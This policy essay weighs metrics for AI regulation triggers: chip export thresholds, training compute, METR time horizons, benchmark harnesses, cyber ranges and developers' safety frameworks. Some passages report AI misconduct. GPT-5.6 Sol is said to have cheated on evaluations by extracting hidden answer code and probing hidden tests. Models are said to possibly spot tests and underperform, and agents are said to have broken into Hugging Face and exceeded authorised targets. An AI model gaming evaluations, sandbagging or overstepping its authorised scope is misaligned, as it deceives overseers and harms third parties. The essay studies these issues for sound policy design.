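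The rule also depends on where the chips are. It covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips in American data centres. National Law Review's reading implies that a Chinese company could rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, although the computing power would be the same as in Norway.

#### What the exporter knows

Crossing 12,000,000 TPP triggers the licence requirement only if the exporter has "knowledge" of it, which US export regulations define to include awareness of a high probability. BIS expects a chip seller to obtain details of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not answer, the seller is presumed to have knowledge, so it cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions. The knowledge requirement makes the trigger depend on evidence about customers as well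 as a calculation about chips. Two sellers could send identical chips to the same data centre on the same day, and only the one that had learned of a Chinese customer would need a licence.

Whether computing power is covered can also depend on whom the data centre's customers serve. The preamble includes computing power for a customer outside the restricted countries if that customer trains models for a restricted company, or merely provides models to one. For example, a Norwegian start-up might rent 1,000 H100s to run its own model, which it sells to 200 businesses, one of them in Shanghai. Someone must then decide whether to count all 1,000 chips towards the threshold or only the small share used for requests from Shanghai.

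An operator must also keep checking after delivery, because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer even if the chips do not move or change owner. A data centre that rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers would therefore need a licence if it signed a contract to rent them another 100, even if it imported no more chips.

#### Restrictions below the threshold

In addition to the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, according to Holland & Knight, BIS now interprets a 2023 export control as covering data centres where a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of total compute. If a small data centre rents 101 of its 200 H100s to a Chinese company, the company gets access to only 1,600,000 TPP, about 13% of the new threshold, but to more than 50% of the data centre's compute.

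BIS maintains that the 2023 control always meant this. Yet WilmerHale point out that BIS had earlier advised that a company providing computing capacity as a service was not exporting anything. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past data centre arrangements contestable. An operator that relied on the older advice must now consider whether to report itself for a violation, which greatly reduces the certainty that a published number should provide.

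Exporters need a licence to send any number of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Secretary may add countries after consulting another senior official. BIS can also require a licence by notice, either to one company or through a published amendment. Aggregate TPP is therefore only one of several things a data centre operator must check, and most of the others are not numerical.

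### Designing chips to fit the limits

The first American controls on AI chips, issued in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it both scored at least 4,800 on the scale later called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

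Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's computing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It then did the same with the H100 to make the H800, which had a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the performance limit. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 because its connections were slow enough. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the restriction by changing whichever was easier. DeepSeek later trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

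In October 2023, BIS replaced the old criteria with two simpler categories (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The new limits used TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density so that buyers could not assemble the same computing power from many small, efficient chips. The rule covered every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, those between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and those between 1,600 and 2,400 with a density of at least 3.2.

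Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, which was 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and a density of about 2.9. But it could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the standard H100's 3,350. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than doing arithmetic, so the H20 was much more useful for this work than you would expect from its TPP. BIS restricted it by letter in April 2025, without first publishing a limit on memory speed.

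The most recent change was based on existing products. In a January 2026 rule, BIS (2026) moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a percent under the new limit.

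| Chip | TPP | Limit that it stayed under |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s between chips, 2022 rule (the chip had 400) |
| H800 | 15,832 | 600 GB/s between chips, 2022 rule (the chip had 400) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,400 TPP, 2023 rule |
| H200 | 15,832 | 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 2026 rule |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 2026 rule |

Exporters still need a licence for the H200 and the MI325X, whose TPP is far above 4,800. BIS reviews licence applications more favourably for chips below 21,000 TPP that also meet other conditions. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000 TPP, does not qualify for this more favourable review.

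Not all of this redesign was evasion, since a limit defines what manufacturers may sell, and a slower chip is partly what the government wanted. The problem was that Nvidia could reduce the quantity the rule limited while keeping much of what customers valued. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her warning might discourage redesign, but it also meant that a company could not rely on the published number when deciding what to build.

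In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS replaced its computing metric, switching from millions of theoretical operations a second to a weighted count of trillions of floating-point operations, following an international agreement the previous December. A drafter should therefore expect to revise the metric as well as the threshold, and give regulated companies some warning of how that will happen.

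### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A chip's speed is close to what chip controls are meant to limit. Training compute is a less direct measure for model controls, because it is an input to the model and the danger comes from what the model can do. In the June 2026 case, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so a FLOP threshold would have treated the protected version and the unrestricted one alike. A jailbreak would not have triggered the threshold either, because it doesn't change training compute.

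#### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers learn to reach the same performance with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If T is the halving time and a capability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP, then after t months it takes

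10²⁶ × 2^(−t/T)

With T = 8, the requirement falls to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years and drops below the EU's threshold after about 27 months. At the ends of T's range, it takes 17 or 47 months to drop below that threshold. A fixed threshold would then miss models with the capability the drafter chose it to catch.

The estimate concerns how well models predict text, and skill at tasks such as network attacks may improve differently. Efficiency also helps the largest developers, who can apply better methods to bigger training runs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that these developers will probably discover new capabilities first and that others will reach them later with less compute. On that view, a high threshold helps to find a new danger but does much less to contain it.

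#### Post-training and distillation

Some gains come from very little additional training. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It reported using 147,000 chip-hours for this, about 5% of what V3 had taken. V3 solved 39.2% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8%. A 5% increase in compute is well within the 30% error the Commission accepts in a FLOP estimate.

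The laws in California and the EU count this extra training but not the computation a model performs for its users after release, even though a model can solve more problems when it works longer or makes many attempts. A customer can increase this computation a hundredfold without changing the model's training compute.

Distillation weakens the link further. DeepSeek trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from R1. The model has only seven billion parameters, but it solved 55.5% of the same competition problems, more than V3 had. Its entire training used less than a tenth of the EU's compute threshold.

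Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, hardly helps. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, R1 would have used around 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate them, about one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train V3. A drafter could add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, but would then have to trace the sources of a developer's data, and almost any training set drawn from recent web pages includes some text written by other models.

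#### Harmless giants and dangerous small models

Compute also doesn't measure a model's purpose. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general one, because a specialized model might help somebody design a pathogen without being large. The November 2026 rule makes the opposite adjustment by excluding computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. BIS considers these systems less of a threat, but a chip's TPP is the same whatever it is used for.

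Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. R1 and its small imitator support her argument, at least for reasoning skills. But both depended on an expensive earlier model, so they do not show that compute is irrelevant.

### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

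Growing budgets push more models over a fixed threshold, even though efficiency gains let some capable models stay under it. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast with 90% intervals that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10²⁶. They also expect each year to add more models than the last. An agency that planned to examine every model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in depth could have enough staff for 103 models but not for 306.

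The number of models covered is much steadier if the threshold moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. A moving threshold keeps an agency's workload manageable, but a model that is as dangerous as before can drop out of scope because others have grown. Other ways of updating the threshold involve the same tradeoff between workload and risk.

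The data-centre threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve. Exceeding 12,000,000 TPP takes 758 H100s but only 223 B300s, so the threshold will cover smaller and smaller installations. The same TPP will also produce more capable models as training methods improve. This may suit a government that wants the strictest possible control, but it would be better to tighten the threshold deliberately.

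### The case for compute

Compute has three advantages that are hard to find in another metric. The first is advance notice. A developer has to plan its chips, data and budget before training begins, so it usually knows months ahead whether a model will pass 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, a run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours, or almost five months on 20,000 chips.

Compute is also easy to check. An agency can compare the developer's estimate with chip purchases, cloud bills and the length of the run, without needing the model's weights or a large set of attack tasks to test it on. Developers still supply most of these figures, and a dishonest one could describe part of a training run as an unrelated experiment. But to hide half of a 10²⁶-operation run, it would have to attribute 35 million chip-hours to something else, and a cloud provider would often have its own record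 of them.

Finally, training compute leaves less room for dispute than the score in the invented network attack test, which depended heavily on how many attempts the Agency allowed. With a fixed definition of training compute, two competent engineers should arrive at similar totals. Training runs also vary in size by many orders of magnitude, so most models are far enough from the threshold that even a 30% error will not change which side they fall on.

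The cost of reaching 10²⁶ FLOP also helps protect small companies from the burden of regulation. If an H100-hour costs $2, the final training run alone costs about $140 million. A developer that can pay that much can also afford to file a report and prepare a model for testing.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as an initial filter for similar reasons. Their argument suits a rule that requires developers to notify the agency of large training runs, with a lower threshold for specialized biological models. The agency could then use the months of training to reserve testers and computing time, and to agree with the developer on which version of the model to test.

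## Capability test results as the metric

A capability evaluation measures danger more directly than training compute does, and could have distinguished Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5. But a score depends on many more choices than a FLOP total does, and by late 2026 the strongest models were reaching the maximum scores on many tests.

### Five tests for a metric

A metric needs five properties before a restriction can safely depend on it:

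- Validity: a higher value means greater danger of the kind the rule is about.
- Repeatability: two competent teams that follow the same protocol on the same model get nearly the same result.
- Range: the metric still separates stronger models from weaker ones around the threshold and above it.
- Resistance to gaming: nobody can change the score much without changing the danger.
- Independence: whoever measures has no stake in the result and can publish it without the developer's permission.

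Training compute is repeatable and has a wide range, since a FLOP total has no maximum, but its validity is poor. Capability tests tend to be more valid but less repeatable and more limited in range. Strength in one property cannot make up for the lack of another, because a trigger based on a repeatable test of the wrong skill will consistently restrict the wrong models.

### How METR fits a time horizon

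METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) calls this length the model's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task in a suite of mostly software work, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and the time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. The model itself may take only minutes to do a task that takes a person 16 hours.

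The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then complete about 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take 3.2 hours and 23% of tasks that take 64 hours. A law that referred to "a time horizon of 16 hours" without a success rate could mean two very different levels of skill.

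The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose almost steadily. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A drafter who spaces tiers of restriction by a constant multiple can't assume that the steps between them are equally large.

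### What a 16-hour trigger would have done

Suppose that a law had restricted every model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR's estimates, with their 95% intervals where available, would have given these results:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 16-hour trigger met? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Yes |
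| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as success | Over 270 hours | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, newer task suite | About one working week | Yes |

The three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from one evaluation in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

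METR normally scores such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3-hour figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest figure amounts to nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Whether the 16-hour trigger restricted Sol would have depended on a scoring convention that the law might not mention.

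The usual convention of scoring cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know what work a model can do honestly. In a restriction, it makes a model that cheats more less likely to be restricted, even though breaking into hidden files is close to what a cyber rule is meant to catch. Scoring cheating as success is also misleading, because a model that finds the answer in a hidden file has not shown that it can do 16 hours of work. A protocol could instead require testers to repair the task, run it again, and report the break-ins separately.

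METR had no robust time-horizon estimate for Sol but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That was reasonable for an evaluator giving its opinion, but an agency that did the same would be using the discretion that a numerical trigger is supposed to remove.

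#### Too few long tasks

METR's suite for Sol had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A 16-hour reading therefore depended heavily on a few tasks whose lengths were partly estimated. When METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

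Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally and finds it very hard to tell capability levels apart in this range. A drafter who set the threshold at 16 hours because it sounded like a serious amount of work would have put it where METR's measurements were becoming unreliable.

Changes to a test suite, the software that runs it or the analysis of its results can also move a model across a threshold. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. A three-hour trigger would have restricted GPT-5 under the new suite but not the old one. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new,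 though the difference may be due to chance. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

All these changes were improvements, and METR published them. A law that depends on time horizons needs to specify in advance which version of the suite and the analysis it uses, and whether later corrections apply to models already tested.

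*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the suite of longer and more open-ended tasks that METR released in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now complete tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, so a 16-hour trigger would soon cover almost every new frontier model. That is the right outcome if a 16-hour horizon marks a real danger, but METR did not design the scale to determine whether it does.

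### Whether a long horizon means danger

Software can check the results of METR's original tasks. The November suite adds tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

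OpenAI's internal figures show a similar gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. A single time horizon also averages over large differences between types of work, where success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

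Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models can complete real tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks take no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI figure is approximate because it includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert in the particular field. At that ratio, a 16-hour task would take the expert 1.6 hours.

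Naam's criticism is strongest against using time horizons to predict automated AI research. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker usually learns quickly whether an exploit works, which makes hacking more like the checkable tasks that models do well. But METR's suite mostly tests software and research engineering, so a model could have a long horizon and still have little skill at breaking into networks. A long horizon is therefore better used to trigger tests for dangerous skills than to trigger restrictions without them.

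### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test. A hypothetical rule with an 80% threshold would have restricted Astra based on the second score but not the first.

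On ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

How much a model reasons before it answers is another setting that affects the score:

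| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the adapter than at maximum effort on the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had found with its previous model. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. A regulator working from press reports could make the same mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses.

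According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with its maker's own tools. A restriction is meant to limit what a determined user could get out of a model, and that user would choose the better harness. The law should therefore list several harnesses, include any that the developer supplies to customers, and count the highest score. Otherwise a developer could advertise one result and report a much lower one to the agency.

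### Errors and ceilings in benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring method. Software usually marks the answers, but it can mark them wrongly. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software repairs. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, an honest model could score no more than 84%, however capable it was, and would never reach a threshold of 85%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

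FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics, had errors in 42% of its problems before Epoch published a corrected version that June. Epoch's experts are capable and had good reason to get the problems right, so an agency that writes its own tests should expect errors too.

Scoring choices can change whether a model crosses a threshold, even if every test problem is sound. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a comparison on a 122-task benchmark in which the leaderboard left out nine of Claude Fable 5.2's tasks because a fallback model had handled them. Suppose a model completes 45 of the other 113 tasks. It scores 39.8% if testers leave out the nine, 36.9% if they count them as failures and 44.3% if they count them as successes. A 40% threshold would restrict the model only if testers counted the nine as successes.

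The hardest benchmarks also go out of date quickly. The best score on FrontierMath's top tier was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% for Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% six months later under the same kind of neutral conditions. If a legislature takes a year to pass a law, the test it names could no longer distinguish between new models by the time the law takes effect.

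A saturated test can still support a single threshold set well below its maximum score. If a score of 40% indicates danger, a model that scores 100% has crossed the threshold, and the agency doesn't need to know by how much. Saturation is a bigger problem for a law that has several tiers or compares new models with those already available, because two models that score 100% may differ greatly in ability.

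An index that combines many benchmarks can measure stronger models than a single benchmark can, but it can hide differences in the skill a restriction is meant to target. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, places models on one scale using results from many tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Fable led by 167 to 164. A trigger at 165 on the overall index would restrict Astra, partly because of its math results, but not Fable, which scored higher on software engineering.

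thezvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity to measure the pace of AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and developers can track it during training. It avoids the problem of models reaching the top score, as they can on a fixed exam. But the result depends on which text the testers use, and perplexity indicates dangerous skills almost as indirectly as training compute does.

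### Simulated cyberattacks

Tests of hacking skill are more clearly connected to harm, but a model's score can vary widely between them. The programmer Willison lists Astra's scores as 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Sol had scored 78.5% and 30.3%, respectively. A 40% trigger would have restricted both models if it used ExploitBench, but only Astra, by 2.4 percentage points, if it used ExploitGym. The law therefore has to name the test as well as the percentage, and the drafter should be able to explain why that test represents the danger.

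A cyber range is a practice network in which a model must link many skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking control of it. One checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

This cyber range test is closer to a usable metric than a time horizon or a set of puzzles. The task resembles the harm a cyber restriction is meant to prevent, and testers can verify whether the model gained control of the network. Because failing at one step can end an attack, the range also tests whether a model can recover from mistakes, which separate short exercises do not. The tester is a public body that does not sell the model.

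The protocol must also specify which version of a model is tested and how many runs the test includes. A trigger set at four complete attacks in ten runs would have restricted the later checkpoint but not the earlier one, though both had the same product name. The law should therefore require a test of the exact version on offer and a new test when the developer changes it. With only ten runs each, both results also have a wide margin of error.

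The drafter must decide whether partial success counts. Suppose model A completes 31 of the 32 steps in all ten runs, while model B completes the entire attack in four runs and only ten steps in each of the other six. B meets the trigger of four complete attacks, and A completes none. By average steps completed, A scores 97% and B 59%. A skilled criminal who could supply the missing step might prefer A. A law aimed at people working with models should therefore count steps, while one aimed at unattended attacks should count complete runs. Either law should also fix how much computation the model may use in each run, since more computation allows more attempts and so more chances to recover from mistakes.

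AISI's range lacks much of what protects a real company. No defenders try to expel the model, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. A model that succeeds on the range can attack a weakly defended network of this kind, but it might not be able to defeat a bank with a security team. Other networks also have different weaknesses. A developer that knew this range well could train a model to fail on it. Using several ranges, including some that no developer has seen, would represent real targets better and be harder to game.

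### Abilities that a test fails to find

A successful attack on a cyber range proves that the model can carry out that attack under those conditions, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. Drawing out that ability, which specialists call elicitation, includes choosing the harness, writing good instructions and giving the model enough time. Weak elicitation understated Sol's ability when it first attempted ARC-AGI-3 without two settings that OpenAI later enabled. A score is therefore closer to a minimum than to an exact measurement, and someone may find a better elicitation method soon after a model is cleared.

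Once a restriction depends on a test result, a developer that runs its own test benefits from running it badly. The law can reduce this problem by requiring the developer to submit every score it has on the named test, including those it uses in advertising, and by letting outsiders run the test with the model's safeguards off. An agency could also require testers to keep changing the harness until further changes no longer raise the score, though someone must define how many changes are enough.

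Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Test environments often look artificial, with tidy file names, unusual permissions and a task that ends as soon as the model solves the problem. A model that notices these signs could behave more carefully than usual or deliberately underperform, for instance if it has learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment in June. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model treats a test like ordinary work, although the observation does not show that Sol hid any ability.

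In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production protections, Sol did so in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. Astra could be better behaved, or it could have learned to spot this kind of test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

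METR found Sol's visible misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. METR added that much less misconduct in future models could be a reason for more concern. Ruling out concealed misconduct would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which outside testers rarely have before a release. A score above a restriction's threshold therefore deserves more confidence than one below it. A law can reflect this by letting a high score trigger the restriction on its own, and by letting a low score clear a model only if the testers followed the full elicitation procedure and found no sign of deliberate failure.

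### Who does the measuring

Outside evaluators test many frontier models, but usually on the developer's terms. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR understood this review to be only a check for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions because of it. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

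METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic (METR, 2026). It had 10 business days of access and used five tasks. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, but METR approved the final text. METR did not set out to check compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the results are useful evidence about Opus 5.5 but do not establish what a restriction would need.

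That autumn, Anthropic gave METR internal data and about 15 staff interviews for a deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but outsiders still cannot check the reasoning.

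A public agency would also have to protect developers' legitimate secrets. It could receive the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality and publish the score, the protocol and the reasons for any departure from it. A metric cannot be binding if developers can veto the result. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports that both companies have proposed criteria for third-party evaluators. Drafters should read the proposals because the companies' engineers know a great deal about testing, but companies subject to a restriction should not choose who measures them.

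### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Developers already use capability thresholds to decide when to strengthen a model's protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the 12 company policies that existed in December 2025. Most consist of words. For biological and chemical weapons, the versions in force at the time included these conditions:

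| Developer | Condition | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons | "significantly help" |
| OpenAI ("High") | The model helps novices to create known threats, compared with tools available in 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Microsoft ("High") | The model helps an expert with a new threat, or a medium-skilled person with a known one | "meaningful uplift" |

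Microsoft defends this approach by arguing that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing. That is a fair reason for a company governing its own releases, because it can quickly reverse a decision and bears much of the loss if it is too cautious, whereas an agency with the same flexibility could shut down someone else's product.

OpenAI's reference to 2021 is worth copying because it fixes the baseline for comparison, although OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful". Meta's policy instead depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a second model with the same ability might fall outside it.

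METR describes two developers, xAI and Magic, as relying much more on quantitative benchmarks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds but lets them choose the thresholds.

People can agree on a measurement and still disagree about whether it meets a threshold stated in words. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI. After reading the report, Cotra thought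 Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Another reader could accept the same estimate and consider 1.9 times fast but not dramatic. A threshold of 2 would limit the dispute to the measurement, but this estimate is too uncertain to settle it because the interval includes 2.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows how a company applies a threshold defined in words rather than numbers when the consequences are serious. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The definition gives no number for "many" and no required success rate.

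In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It took a similar precaution on 7 August, when it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began rolling the model out two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group has access to the full capabilities.

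OpenAI therefore acted in August on a possibility that it could not rule out, well before it classified the model. This presumption in favour of caution suits a test that can prove an ability more easily than its absence. A public rule could likewise presume, for instance, that a model is dangerous once it completes a listed attack range in any of ten runs, unless the developer shows that the range was defective or that the model could not repeat the attack on comparable networks. Both checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview would have met that condition.

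## Estimated harm, incidents and strength of protections as the metric

A capability score measures what a model can do in a test. The harm the model causes also depends on how many people try to misuse it, how much it helps them, whether its protections stop them and how well their targets are defended. A trigger based on these factors can track harm more closely, but most of them are harder to measure before release than test performance.

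### A tolerable level of risk

The most direct trigger would set a maximum level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes limits that combine the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a limit might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

A limit on expected harm uses the same unit for different dangers. Without such a limit, a law could unintentionally tolerate far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

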